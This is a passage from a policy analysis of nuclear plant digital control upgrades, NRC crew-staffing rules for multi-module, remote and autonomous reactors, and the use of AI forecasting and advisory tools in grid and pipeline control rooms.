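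They also had little to object to. Duke said the new system looked and felt like the old one apart from a few extra indicator lights and digital readouts. The computers were in cabinets, and operators kept most of their familiar controls. The 2006 question about manual backup did involve operators, but it was mainly about what equipment the NRC would require to protect against a common-cause failure.

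Staff found the human factors problems after the approval, during simulator training, system tests and procedure writing. Duke had added a separate backup for emergency injection to deal with common-cause software failure, and this backup could change how operators should run the systems.

A second problem was that the designers had not fully considered how technicians would keep the protection working during routine tests with the reactor running. NRC staff missed this in their safety evaluation because they did not yet have the test procedures, the kind of document Duke had planned to supply later. Oconee is therefore better evidence that the project considered people's tasks too late than that human factors review slowed it down. A task analysis that included maintenance, as NUREG-0711 recommends, might have found the testing problem before the system was built.

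### The objections to Olkiluoto 3

At Oconee, Duke kept the project small by reusing the existing sensors and actuators and avoiding links between the protection system and other digital control systems. Olkiluoto 3 was almost entirely digital, so the Finnish regulator, STUK, had to consider how a fault in one system could affect the others.

Construction began in 2005. In December 2008, STUK's director general, Jukka Laaksonen, wrote to Areva's chief executive to complain about the lack of progress in designing the plant's automation. The British regulator, which was assessing the same reactor type, the EPR, raised a formal issue about its control architecture on 16 April 2009. In November 2009, the Finnish, British and French regulators published a joint statement.

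The regulators' main objection was that the safety systems were not independent enough of the systems that run the plant in normal conditions. They found too many complex connections between the two in the original design. If an ordinary controller fails and disturbs the reactor, the safety system has to deal with the consequences, so the same fault must not disable both.

Areva replied that it had divided the protection system into independent subsystems, which used different functions to respond to the same event. For example, one might react to pressure and another to temperature. This helps if designers have chosen the wrong pressure limit, but much less if the error is in basic software that both subsystems share. STUK required an automatic hardwired backup in case the plant lost all its digital control systems.

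Less than three months after the joint statement, the NRC approved Oconee's protection system, which used the same Teleperm XS platform. The decisions were consistent because the European regulators assessed how an entire plant's systems fitted together, while the NRC assessed a replacement with few digital connections to the rest of the plant. Approval of a platform is therefore little evidence that a particular plant's architecture is acceptable.

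The control systems were an important cause of Olkiluoto 3's delay, but only one of several. By the time of the joint statement, the project was already about three years late, partly because of problems with the concrete foundation and the welding of the containment's steel liner. In 2012 the owner, TVO, still cited automation engineering when it postponed start-up again. Damage to the feedwater pumps caused a further delay in 2022. Much of this work overlapped, so it is not possible to say reliably how many years the control systems added.

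The crew tests are easier to rule out as a cause of the dispute over the architecture, because they took place in 2019, ten years after the joint statement.

### Limerick and the newer American reviews

The project at Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, is more ambitious than the one at Oconee. In September 2022 its owner, Constellation, applied to replace several analog protection systems with a single digital one. Combining them makes common-cause failure a more serious concern, because one error could affect functions that used to be in separate equipment.

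Constellation has also put operators through tests while its designers could still make changes. *Human and Technology Integration Evaluation of Advanced Automation and Data Visualization* (Kovesdi, Mohon and Wilhite, 2023) describes full-scale tests that Idaho National Laboratory developed with companies planning large digital upgrades, including Constellation. The methods include timelines for manual actions and ratings of workload and situation awareness. Such tests can reveal operating problems like the one Duke found after approval. They add work for the owner, but that work is not itself a delay in the NRC's review.

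Under the NRC's newer review process, Waterford 3 in Louisiana received approval for a digital upgrade in 13 months, compared with 24 for Oconee's second application. According to the NRC's *Licensing and Inspection Lessons Learned from Recent DI&C Modernization* (2022), the owner applied in July 2020 to replace the system that calculates the reactor core's safety margins, and received approval in August 2021. But Waterford was replacing only one system and had used digital core calculators before, so the comparison overstates how much faster the newer process is.

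The licensing process changed in a way Duke would have welcomed. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reported that the NRC was preparing to approve applications before the owner had finished testing the system. Earlier approval lowers the risk of building expensive equipment that the NRC then rejects. But more problems will surface after approval, so inspectors have to follow the project through testing and installation.

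### What the NRC proposed in 2026

On 20 November 2026, the NRC published a request for comments on a draft revision of Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22 and its supplement (Federal Register document 2026-23629). The draft removes the wording that owners had read as barring them from replacing protection systems under 10 CFR 50.59, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the notice, *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The NRC said this wording "gave a mistaken impression". Comments are due within 30 days of publication, and the NRC will then decide whether to issue the revision.

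The NRC is right that the supplement did not say the rule excluded these systems, only that its guidance was not meant for them. But an owner would have had to defend a major safety change without guidance written for it, and few would have wanted to be the first to do so.

Some of these projects would still need a licence review under the revision. For example, Duke's second application stated that the Oconee upgrade required a change to the technical specifications, and that change alone would have required NRC approval.

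Where an owner can use the rule, common-cause failure is the difficult question. A qualitative assessment can cite good design and careful development as reasons to consider a shared software error sufficiently unlikely. But in 2022, NRC staff said they would reject risk calculations in licence applications that took similar credit for the most important systems. The two positions may be compatible, since the first applies to deciding whether the owner needs permission and the second to the review itself. The final guidance should explain how they fit together, because otherwise an owner could avoid the stricter test by concluding that no application is needed.

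Human factors work would also depend more on the owner. *The Strategic Value of Human Factors Engineering in Control Room Modernization* (Hugo, Kovesdi and Joe, 2018) reports that the human factors side of these evaluations is difficult to interpret, that utilities do not typically employ qualified human factors engineers, and that engineering organizations often leave the interface until late in a project. NRC inspectors can examine the owner's evaluation afterwards, but by then the new controls may already be installed.

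The July 2026 licensing proposal is much broader. It would amend eight parts of the NRC's regulations, including Part 50, which contains both 10 CFR 50.59 and the control-room clause adopted after Three Mile Island. It would not amend Part 55, which governs operators' licences. Human factors is not among the proposal's major provisions, so the duty to apply it appears to remain, though this will depend on the clause's exact wording in the final rule.

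The September proposal on licensing control-room staff is more likely to affect operators. gHale reports that it would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants.

### Did the review deter useful upgrades?

The industry argues that slow and unpredictable reviews have kept plants on ageing equipment. Nearly all American utilities have extended their reactors' licences to 60 years, and some want 80, while analog parts are becoming harder to find. Digital systems can also check themselves continuously and warn operators of faults, a benefit the NRC recognizes.

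In Reuters Events' *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization*, industry representative Connelly said that moving systems from analog to digital had reduced the forced loss rate, which measures electricity lost to unplanned shutdowns and power reductions, by 95 percent. The article also cites a survey in which 39 percent of nuclear firms named lack of regulatory progress as the biggest obstacle to digital technology.

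The 95 percent figure measures lost production rather than safety, and it may be due in large part to systems that owners could already replace without approval. At Oconee, faults in analog equipment caused shutdowns in the 1990s, and Duke responded by adding digital redundancy to non-safety systems such as the turbine and rod controls. It did much of this while the protection system was still waiting for a licence. We therefore can't tell from the figure what plants lost by keeping analog protection for longer.

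The actions of other owners after Oconee are better evidence of deterrence. In 2011, Nuclear News wrote that the industry was watching the project and that the question was probably how soon others would convert. Nine years later, the owner of Turkey Point in Florida was meeting with the NRC to prepare an application for a similar replacement. The slow reviews probably discouraged some owners, but so did the price. Duke put the cost of its new system at $250 million, and NS Energy gives about $300 million for all three reactors. Low electricity prices for much of the decade also made any large investment in an old plant harder to justify.

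The NRC had good reasons for caution. It had concluded from experience that quality assurance alone did not reliably prevent common-cause failures, even in high-integrity systems. Plant owners usually have time to deal with the growing problem of an analog protection system that is hard to maintain, but a hidden error in a new digital system might go unnoticed until the reactor needs protection.

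Those reasons justify a demanding review, but not an unpredictable one. Duke had to apply before the NRC had decided how independent the channels had to be, and then had to answer questions about common-cause failure that it thought were settled. The NRC could have published its 20 communication criteria before 2005 without relaxing any of them.

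## Running several reactors, or an autonomous one, with fewer operators

Replacing a protection system, as Duke did at Oconee, leaves the crew much as it was. Developers of small reactors want fewer operators per reactor, mainly to save money. Under the usual American rules, a 50-megawatt reactor needs the same minimum crew as a 1,000-megawatt one, which means twenty times as many operators for each unit of electricity. Some developers plan to run a dozen reactors from one room. Others want to run them from a distant control centre or automate most of their operation.

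### The staffing table and its exceptions

A table in 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets the minimum crew. The NRC published the rule in July 1983, after Three Mile Island, so that every shift would have enough licensed people for emergencies as well as normal operation. One operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two reactor operators. Two reactors that share a control room need at least five people, since the same two senior operators can cover both. The rule also requires a licensed person at the controls of every reactor that contains fuel.

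The table was not meant for a control room with a dozen reactors. *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, points out that a footnote would suggest six people for three reactors. Beyond that, the rule gives no guidance except one licensed person per reactor.

A company that wants a smaller crew must ask for an exemption. NUREG-1791, guidance the NRC published in 2005, explains how NRC staff judge these requests. The company must show that its plan would keep the public about as safe as the table would. It starts with a task analysis, identifies the conditions that would demand the most of the crew, estimates the workload, and has crews work through those conditions on a simulator.

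Reviewers care most about whether the crews complete their tasks, but they also look at workload and situation awareness.

### NuScale's twelve reactors and three operators

The American company NuScale Power has taken this approach furthest. It designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors, called modules, each producing up to 50 megawatts of electricity. Operators would run all of them from one room.

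| Basis | Reactors in one room | Licensed operators on shift |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing table | 1 | 4 |
| Staffing table | 2 | 5 |
| Footnote to the table | 3 | 6 |
| NuScale's original plan | 12 | 6 |
| NuScale's revised plan | 12 | 3 |

NuScale tested the original plan in August 2016. Nuclear Engineering International reports that two crews each ran three demanding scenarios over two weeks, and that the NRC audited one of them. The NRC accepted the six-person crew, though in an NRC transcript a member of the advisory committee says that many members were confused about who did what.

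NuScale then halved the planned crew to two senior operators and one reactor operator. One senior operator would be both shift manager and control-room supervisor. The plan also dropped the shift technical advisor, an engineer the NRC had required on each shift since Three Mile Island to question the crew's diagnosis.

According to the NRC's safety evaluation, which NuScale Power (2021) published with the approved plan, two crews ran three new test scenarios, all more severe than the accidents the plant must be designed to withstand. One ended in core damage that the crew could not prevent, which NuScale intended to be stressful. Another combined a serious event at one reactor with further problems at a second. In the third, a single event affected all the reactors, and the crew had to shut them down manually.

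The crews finished every task except an administrative one with no time limit, which they had put aside to deal with a reactor. Average workload ratings on the NASA scale ranged from 10 to 28 out of 100, depending on the operator's position. The highest single rating was a supervisor's 80 for frustration. Situation awareness scores averaged 97 percent and never fell below 90.

These are good results from very few trials. If six trials were independent and all succeeded, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be 39 percent. If each crew's later trials added no information beyond its first, only two results would be independent, and the bound would be 78 percent.

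The operators had also taken part in NuScale's earlier integrated system validation (ISV), although the NRC's general guidance excludes people who have been in previous evaluations. NuScale said it chose them for their availability and location, without considering their past performance. They received another 30 hours of simulator training, which included only 3 of the 20 events in the test scenarios.

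The tests were also easier than operation under the plan could be, because all three operators were in the room when each scenario began, while the plan lets one of them be anywhere on the site. NRC staff asked about this, and NuScale answered that the third person would have ample time to return. Another provision allows the crew to be one short for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, which would leave two people for twelve reactors. The NRC concluded that two could manage, which is plausible for this design, but no crew demonstrated it.

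### Why the NRC accepted the plan

The strongest evidence for the three-person crew is that the reactor needs little from its operators. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, operators don't need to do anything for 72 hours in any accident the plant is designed to withstand. They can easily trip a module and leave it to passive cooling. The analyses rely on only two operator actions, both in much rarer accidents, and one person can perform either from the control room.

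The NRC made these features conditions of its approval. A plant can use the staffing plan only if its safety analysis doesn't rely on operator action in design-basis accidents, and if it has no more than two important human actions, both easy to recognize. NuScale was already planning to raise each module's output from 50 to 60 megawatts. If the extra power created new tasks for operators, the plan would need further evaluation before a plant could use it.

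The interface also has to keep the features the NRC relied on, including a continuous display of each reactor's safety functions with links to the right procedures, alarms sorted into tiers, and a screen of trends for all 12 modules.

Dropping the technical advisor was harder to justify. NuScale reviewed the 32 tasks it had originally given the advisor and found that most of them duplicated the supervisor's. That overlap is a weak argument for removing the advisor, who is supposed to look at the same plant as the supervisor and perhaps reach a different conclusion. Extra supervisors at Chooz did not correct the crew's mistaken view in time, but that is not a good reason to have fewer of them.

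The NRC had better reasons for not requiring an advisor at NuScale's plant. NuScale's software continuously checks the safety functions that an advisor at a conventional plant checks by going from one instrument to another. The second senior operator can check the supervisor's work. And an advisor matters less if the crew has no urgent decisions to make.

The committee agreed but recommended adding an independent engineer during the first start-up and rise to full power, until operators had experience with several modules. It also warned that crews might become overconfident in the computer interface, and wanted them to practise with confusing partial failures as well as a complete failure. One member, Dennis Bley, attached a paper on the value of an independent advisor.

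A future applicant can cite the approval when requesting an exemption, but it does not license a plant. No three-person crew has yet run twelve real reactors. The advisory committee expects to re-examine matters such as the training programme and the independence of each module's protection system. For NuScale's later US460 design, the NRC found the control-room design process acceptable but noted that the design was not yet complete.

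### Wrong units, divided attention and shared disturbances

When operators run several identical reactors from one room, they may pick the right valve on the wrong reactor. On a screen, twelve versions of the same page might differ only in a number at the top. Designers can put each reactor's controls in a separate part of the room, so that the operator has to walk to them. That makes a mix-up less likely but slows down an operator who is dealing with two reactors at once. NuScale provides a standing workstation for each reactor module as well as shared displays.

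Operators' attention is also limited, and the keyhole effect now applies to whole reactors. While the crew deals with trouble on one module, they may miss a slow leak on another. The trend screen for all 12 modules is meant to prevent this, but it helps only if an operator looks at it.

Disturbances shared by several reactors are probably the hardest to staff for. A storm that disconnects the plant from the grid affects every reactor at the same moment, as would an error in software that they all share. Estimates that assume independent faults understate how often several reactors will need attention at once, as they understate how often redundant safety channels will fail together. For example, if each of twelve reactors independently had a 1 percent chance of needing urgent attention in any given hour, at least one would need it in about 11 percent of hours, but two or more would in only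 about 0.6 percent, so a small crew would look ample.

Time limits are much harder to meet when one operator must act on several reactors. If shutting down a reactor by hand takes two minutes, one operator needs 24 minutes to shut down twelve, and three operators sharing the job need eight. NuScale's crews had many such actions to perform in the scenario that affected all the modules, but they were under no time pressure. If a design did impose a deadline, it would have to be tested to see whether the crew could get to the last reactor in time.

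### Two operators at Halden

There is little independent research on crews running several reactors. *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research* (Blackett, 2023) describes a small 2019 Halden Reactor Project study. Researchers set up three copies of a simple reactor simulator in one room. Each reactor had a large overview screen and two smaller screens on a desk, and operators could control a reactor only from its own desk. Two experienced former control-room operators, tested one at a time, worked through increasingly complex scenarios.

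Both managed to run the three reactors. Switching between reactors seemed to increase their workload but did not appear to cause errors or unfinished tasks. The researchers did not confirm any confusion between units.

Two participants are too few to show that confusion is rare. Even if half of all operators would mix up the reactors in such a session, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of the two did. The room's arrangement also made confusion unlikely, and a spoken alarm identified the reactor in trouble.

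The simulator also limited the study. The International Atomic Energy Agency had provided it free as a teaching tool, and it had only 16 alarm tiles per reactor and no alarm sounds. Halden staff added sounds and messages, which they had to trigger by hand from another computer. The staff could not reproduce a flood of alarms from several reactors at once, the situation in which a lone operator would most need help. The simulator had no electrical systems, so the researchers could not ask operators to trace an electrical fault.

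When the Halden team reviewed the set-up in 2020, it judged the room layout and displays good enough for research but the alarm system unsuitable without extensive redesign. The pandemic had meanwhile forced the team to postpone further studies with licensed operators. The 2019 study was useful for finding out what a better experiment would need, and Blackett largely presents it that way.

### Two kinds of plant under Part 53

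NuScale had to ask for exceptions to a rule written for other reactors, but Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework for commercial plants, addresses the need for operators in the rule itself. The framework was published on 30 March 2026 and is optional, so companies can still apply under the older rules (eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026). It took effect on 29 April, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), which lists reduced staffing requirements among the framework's features.

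The rule classifies plants by whether their operators must help limit the consequences of an accident. A plant that needs their help is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", and one that can limit the consequences without them is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility".

Operators and senior operators at an interaction-dependent plant need individual licences, as they do today. A self-reliant plant instead uses "generally licensed reactor operators". A regulation grants a general licence to anyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not license each person separately.

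Under the eCFR, even a self-reliant plant must have a staffing plan that provides enough generally licensed operators to monitor the fuelled reactors continually and to make sure that someone is always responsible for them. One of these operators may also have to approve an emergency departure from the plant's licence, which is allowed when the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would obviously provide it.

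That last duty fits awkwardly with the rest, because deciding to break a licence condition in an emergency takes a good understanding of the plant, and the classification assumes that its operators don't need one. Such an emergency should be very rare at a self-reliant plant. But if one happened, the analysis behind the classification would probably have missed something, and the operator would face an event nobody had prepared for.

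According to Morrow and Hughes Green, classification is also key to how broad and deep an applicant's HFE work must be. Both kinds of plant have to apply HFE "in all locations where human activities are expected" to support safety or emergency response. This goes beyond the control room named in the older clause. But a company that shows its plant is self-reliant can expect a lighter review of its operators' tasks. NRC reviewers should therefore examine that claim at least as closely as they examine a short list of important human actions, and for the same reason.

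The NRC still has practical questions to settle. *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of NRC slides from the month before the agency published the rule, lists staffing validation, new examination standards and the choice between general and individual licences among the matters the agency expected to consider.

### The proposed rule for microreactors

Part 57 would go further. It is meant for microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory and in some cases to carry by truck, and for other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC published the proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), on 1 May 2026.

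The NRC chose to define these reactors by fuel mass and accident dose rather than by power. According to NRC slides, a reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of heavy metal, essentially its uranium or similar fuel. Across a broad range of design-basis accidents, nobody outside the controlled area could receive more than 1 rem, roughly what an American gets from natural background radiation in three years. The slides also describe the intended reactors as able to prevent or limit accidents without active systems or operator intervention.

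According to the NRC's summary of the proposal, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation. POWER Magazine reports that a single licensed operator might be allowed to oversee a fleet. That would be a much larger step than NuScale's, because the reactors could be at different sites, with different weather, neighbours and maintenance problems.

Comments on the NRC's proposed microreactor licensing rule closed on 15 June. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a law firm's summary, lists remote and autonomous operation among the subjects on which the NRC asked specific questions. The rule was still not final in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the first major reactor rule completed under the president's order to speed up licensing was a different one, which lets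 applicants reuse data from government demonstration reactors.

### Operating from a distance

*Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, says some reactor developers regard remote operation as essential to their business. The report describes the idea as new to the nuclear industry and focuses mainly on the security of the remote centre and its connections. Remote operation is attractive because one centre could serve many reactors. In *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues expect companies to propose it for these economies of scale.

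A remote operator cannot feel the plant's vibration, hear its noise or walk through it, and so depends entirely on the screen. Safety also depends on the connection, which Morrow and Hughes Green argue must work during abnormal events and cyberattacks as well as in normal operation. If staff at the site share the work, everyone must know who has authority, or they may hesitate or act against one another. *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors* (Kuula, Heikkilä and Wahlström, 2026) lists remote staff, central management of several plants and smaller crews among the main human factors challenges.

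The designer also has to decide what a reactor should do when it loses contact with its operators. Shutting down is the obvious choice for safety, but if ten reactors depend on the same centre, a failure there would shut down all ten, and the operators would have to restart them one after another. Letting the reactors keep running would avoid this but leave them temporarily unsupervised.

The NRC published a research letter on remote operation, RIL 2026-01, on 13 April 2026 and one on autonomous operation, RIL 2026-02, on 1 May (NRC, *Research Information Letters*, 2026). RIL 2026-01 identifies the main human factors problems and recommends what future guidance should contain. Work on autonomy is at an earlier stage. RIL 2026-02 defines terms such as "autonomous operations" and discusses what evidence and guidance reviewers would need.

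The letter on autonomy came out on the same day as the Part 57 proposal, so the NRC was proposing to permit autonomous operation while its researchers were still working out how to review it. That may be reasonable, because rulemaking is slow and the guidance could be ready when the first application arrives. But an early applicant could have to design a system before the regulator has decided what it will accept, as Duke did at Oconee.

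### What "autonomous" leaves for people to do

Engineers at Purdue University in Indiana recently adjusted the power of a small teaching and research reactor remotely and automatically in real time, which Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes as a first for the United States. The test is evidence that this kind of control can work, but it doesn't show how well a person could supervise ten commercial reactors controlled this way, or what that person should do when the control software is wrong.

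Reactor designers use "autonomous" for different arrangements. *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, a report by Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, considers designs ranging from highly automated to fully autonomous. The remaining person's expected role matters more to the human factors review than the label. Morrow and Hughes Green sharply distinguish designs in which people can only shut the reactor down from those in which they may have to intervene in conditions nobody anticipated.

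A person who can only shut the reactor down has a fairly simple job. They need a reliable sign that something is wrong and a control that works even if the main software has failed. They do not have to find the cause. If they are in doubt, they can shut the reactor down, and if the shutdown was unnecessary, the owner loses some electricity. One person could probably do this for many reactors, provided the owner does not punish unnecessary shutdowns. The job is also easy to test because it involves one action and one deadline.

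But shutting down a reactor makes it safe only if it can then cool itself unaided. The Three Mile Island reactor shut down as designed, and much of its core still melted. The shutdown-only role therefore depends on passive cooling and on the maintenance that keeps it working.

Someone who is expected to diagnose a fault and intervene needs far more. They have to know what the automation has been doing, what its current actions are meant to achieve and where it stops being reliable. They also need regular practice, which is hard to get when the software does the job nearly all the time, as Bainbridge described. And although one person can watch many reactors, they can probably diagnose only one at a time. Morrow and Hughes Green expect long spells of low engagement followed by sudden peaks in mental demand to be more pronounced in advanced reactors than in today's plants. NuScale's low average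 workload ratings do little to resolve this concern, because they came from busy scenarios and the problem starts in the quiet hours beforehand.

NuScale's crew is somewhere in between. It can usually trip a module and let it cool, but it must also recognize and perform two important actions and is responsible for making sense of whatever else happens.

It would be most dangerous to staff a plant only for shutdown and then rely on the same people to rescue it from an unforeseen fault. An applicant can guard against this by stating which faults it expects people to diagnose and testing crews on those faults while other reactors also need attention. If it expects them to diagnose none, the safety analysis should show that the plant stays safe when the operator only presses the shutdown button, and when the operator never presses it.

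## How AI is used in grid and pipeline control rooms

Companies have run electricity grids and pipelines remotely for decades. Their control rooms can be hundreds of miles from the equipment, so operators depend on screens and communication links, much as a remote reactor operator would. Conventional automation already handles most of the tasks that require a fast response. So far, AI has mainly added forecasts and, more recently, advice for operators.

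### What grid operators do

A grid must supply as much electricity as its customers use at every moment, without overloading any line. Operators also try to ensure that it could keep running after losing any single line or power plant. In North America, balancing authorities match supply to demand, transmission operators switch lines, and reliability coordinators monitor a whole region and can order the others to act.

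| Timescale | What automation does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Disconnects a faulty line, and may cut a generator's output to protect other lines | Find out afterwards what happened |
| Seconds | Adjusts generators to hold the frequency steady | Watch for a shortage of reserves |
| About five minutes | Works out the cheapest output for each power plant and sends instructions | Correct bad data and override the result if necessary |
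| Minutes to half an hour | Simulates the loss of each important line or plant (contingency analysis) | Switch lines, change plants' output or disconnect customers |
| Days to months | Studies the effects of planned maintenance | Approve, move or refuse each outage |

Operators face their hardest decisions when contingency analysis shows that one more failure could overload the grid. CAISO operates California's grid and is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Its slides, *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026), list several such decisions from that summer. On 16 June, with a wildfire threatening lines in Nevada, CAISO ordered customers disconnected to prevent a cascade of failures. On 2 July it limited the output of SunZia, a large wind project, because of doubts about how the contingency analysis modelled an automatic protection scheme there. On 27 July it declared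 part of the grid insecure because the software could not find a solution for some of the simulated failures.

In the two July cases, the operators had to work with an unreliable model of the grid. An AI adviser that relied on the same model would have been least useful when they most needed help.

### What pipeline controllers do

A pipeline controller starts and stops pumps or compressors, opens and closes valves, and follows a delivery schedule that may run for weeks. Oil moves at little more than walking pace, but a change in pressure travels along the pipe at roughly a kilometre a second. Local devices therefore relieve high pressure or shut down the pumps without waiting for the controller. The controller has more time but must work out what an unexpected reading means.

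In July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. The leak-detection software raised alarms, but control room staff attributed them to a vapour bubble in the line. They restarted the pumps twice and did not learn of the leak until 17 hours after the rupture. The National Transportation Safety Board found that 81 percent of the spilled oil had entered the line during the two restarts. As at Three Mile Island, the crew had a harmless explanation for the readings and acted on it.

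Conventional leak detection compares the oil entering a pipeline with the oil leaving it, allowing for changes in the amount inside. If a line carries 10,000 barrels an hour and its meters leave an uncertainty of 1 percent, a leak of 100 barrels an hour could go unnoticed and lose 2,400 barrels a day. A lower alarm threshold would catch smaller leaks but also cause more false alarms when pumps start or valves move. Machine learning models trained to recognize normal starts and stops can help.

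Even with better software, controllers may still find it hard to judge whether a leak alarm is real. If a detector gives one false alarm a week and the line has one real leak in ten years, controllers see about 520 false alarms for each real one. Halving the false alarms leaves 260, which is still enough for controllers to learn that any given alarm is probably false.

Errors are usually less serious in pump optimization, where software recommends which pumps to run, and how fast, to meet the schedule with the least electricity. A poor recommendation usually only wastes money, provided that separate devices enforce the pressure limits.

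Leak detection and pump optimization are plausible uses of AI in pipeline control rooms, but there is much less public evidence of particular deployments than there is for the grid. Pipeline companies publish little about which of their leak detectors and pump optimizers use machine learning, and less about how controllers respond to these tools.

### Forecasting, the established use

According to *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* (Zheng, 2025), ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, has used neural networks for more than 20 years to forecast demand up to seven days ahead. Its target for average error is 1.8 percent from October to May and 2.6 percent in summer. When demand is 15,000 megawatts, a 1.8 percent error is 270 megawatts, about the output of a modest gas-fired plant. Operators keep reserves to cover such errors.

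ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts how much charge is left in the state's batteries and how much power large flexible customers will use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes both forecasting tools as deployed. They update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages the results of several models, and a separate neural network supplements it in some kinds of extreme weather.

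Forecasting models have difficulty with extreme weather because they have few examples to learn from. In February 2021, demand in Texas reached 69 gigawatts, above the 67 that planners had allowed for an extreme winter (Kroposki, 2025, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*). Power plants were also failing in the cold, and ERCOT's operators had to order large cuts in supply to customers within minutes. A model that was very accurate on ordinary days would have been little help to them.

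ISO New England has also developed a tool that predicts which transmission lines the weather is likely to knock out. It uses forecasts and data such as snow density and the amount of foliage. It alerts operators to lines at elevated risk, and they decide what to do.

Demand forecasts are easy to score because they can be compared with actual demand a few hours later, but advice is much harder to judge because nobody sees what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently.

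### Advice on outages, congestion and alarms

The best-documented advisory tool now in use is one that reviews maintenance requests at CAISO. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which sells the tool and built it with CAISO, describes it in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Every day, CAISO's reliability coordinator receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Staff must make sure that the outages don't combine to leave the grid short of power or unable to survive another failure.

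Each night, the software analyses more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks how each outage is modelled, estimates its effect on the market, compares the request with earlier ones and flags anomalies. A second part of the system answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and alerts staff as conditions change. Reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

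At the end of 2025, *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025) still described CAISO's AI outage management tool as a pilot. It was in production by the time of Khuhro's account of a 2026 industry meeting. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the developers started by meeting more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked. These meetings were sensible preparation, loosely similar to a task analysis, but they did not test how well people perform with the finished tool.

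The published results are mostly about speed. Reviewing a day's outages used to take around 40 hours of staff time, or about three and a half minutes per request if spread evenly over 700 requests. Khuhro gives no figures on how many dangerous combinations the software misses, or whether reviewers catch more of them with it than without it.

When asked at the meeting about missed events, the panel recommended comparing AI with older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. Keeping people involved works only if they still look at requests that the software has passed. The obvious way to save 40 hours is for reviewers to spend their time on the flagged requests, but then nobody may look closely at the rest.

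The Dutch grid company TenneT has used an AI tool, GridOptions, in its control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and they choose one and carry it out themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI decision aids in a transmission control room and describes such deployments as still at an early stage. Having several plans gives operators a reason to compare them instead of accepting a single answer, although the comparison helps less if all the plans rest on the same mistaken picture of the grid.

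Tools that summarize alarms are at an earlier stage. The Electric Power Research Institute's language-model tool, aLLarMa, ranks alarms and answers questions about them in plain English, and is free for testing (EPRI, 2026). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) describes an alarm dashboard that the National Laboratory of the Rockies is developing to run on local computers. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US energy department is funding AI tools to support operators in real time, so more such work is coming. The operators at Three Mile Island would have welcomed an alarm summary, but a summary has to leave something out, and the crew can't easily tell whether an omitted alarm was important.

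### Acting with or without approval

None of these grid operators reports using AI to switch lines or change a power plant's output, even with an operator's approval. PJM, which coordinates the grid across much of the eastern United States, uses AI to check applications from companies that want to connect new power plants. On real-time work, its chief strategy officer says PJM is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). *Market Insight*, from the market-research firm Verdantix, also describes the use of AI for autonomous real-time control as limited.

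Khuhro calls some of CAISO's software agents "autonomous" because an event can start them without a person's request. These agents analyse, monitor and advise but don't operate the grid, so the term needs the same care here as with reactors.

A neural network that forecasts demand can also change what generators do, even though it has no control over them. Grid operators feed demand forecasts into the software that schedules and dispatches power plants, and nobody approves each of the software's instructions separately. This is the closest that AI in ordinary service comes to acting without approval. A bad forecast can do real harm, although operators can override the dispatch and fast automatic controls correct small errors.

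*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), from a team at the French grid company RTE, argues that operators can't keep up with a more complicated grid by watching more and more screens. It proposes an assistant that would work through problems with the operator.

RTE and TenneT are partners in AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic that began in October 2023, according to ZHAW's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation (AI4REALNET)*. The project's assistant combines an operator's interface with a grid simulator and software agents that learn by trial and error, and it can raise alarms (AI4REALNET, 2026). The project has released parts of this work as open-source software. LF Energy hosts the software and lists it at the early "Sandbox" stage.

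Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that one aim is to move the assistant from simulation to real operation and have it alert the operator when gaps in the data prevent full autonomy. Alerting the operator is better than continuing regardless. But, as in the automation Bainbridge described, the operator would receive the problems that the software could not solve, along with the same incomplete data.

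### Few tests with operators

Very few published experiments have studied grid operators working with AI tools, and there is even less evidence for pipeline controllers. In one early evaluation, researchers added a neural network that recommended actions to a simulation of real-time contingency analysis. They developed ways to measure users' trust and mental workload, but their published usability observations came from a single pilot participant. A test that small can reveal problems with the screen design, but it is far too small to show whether operators would reject bad advice.

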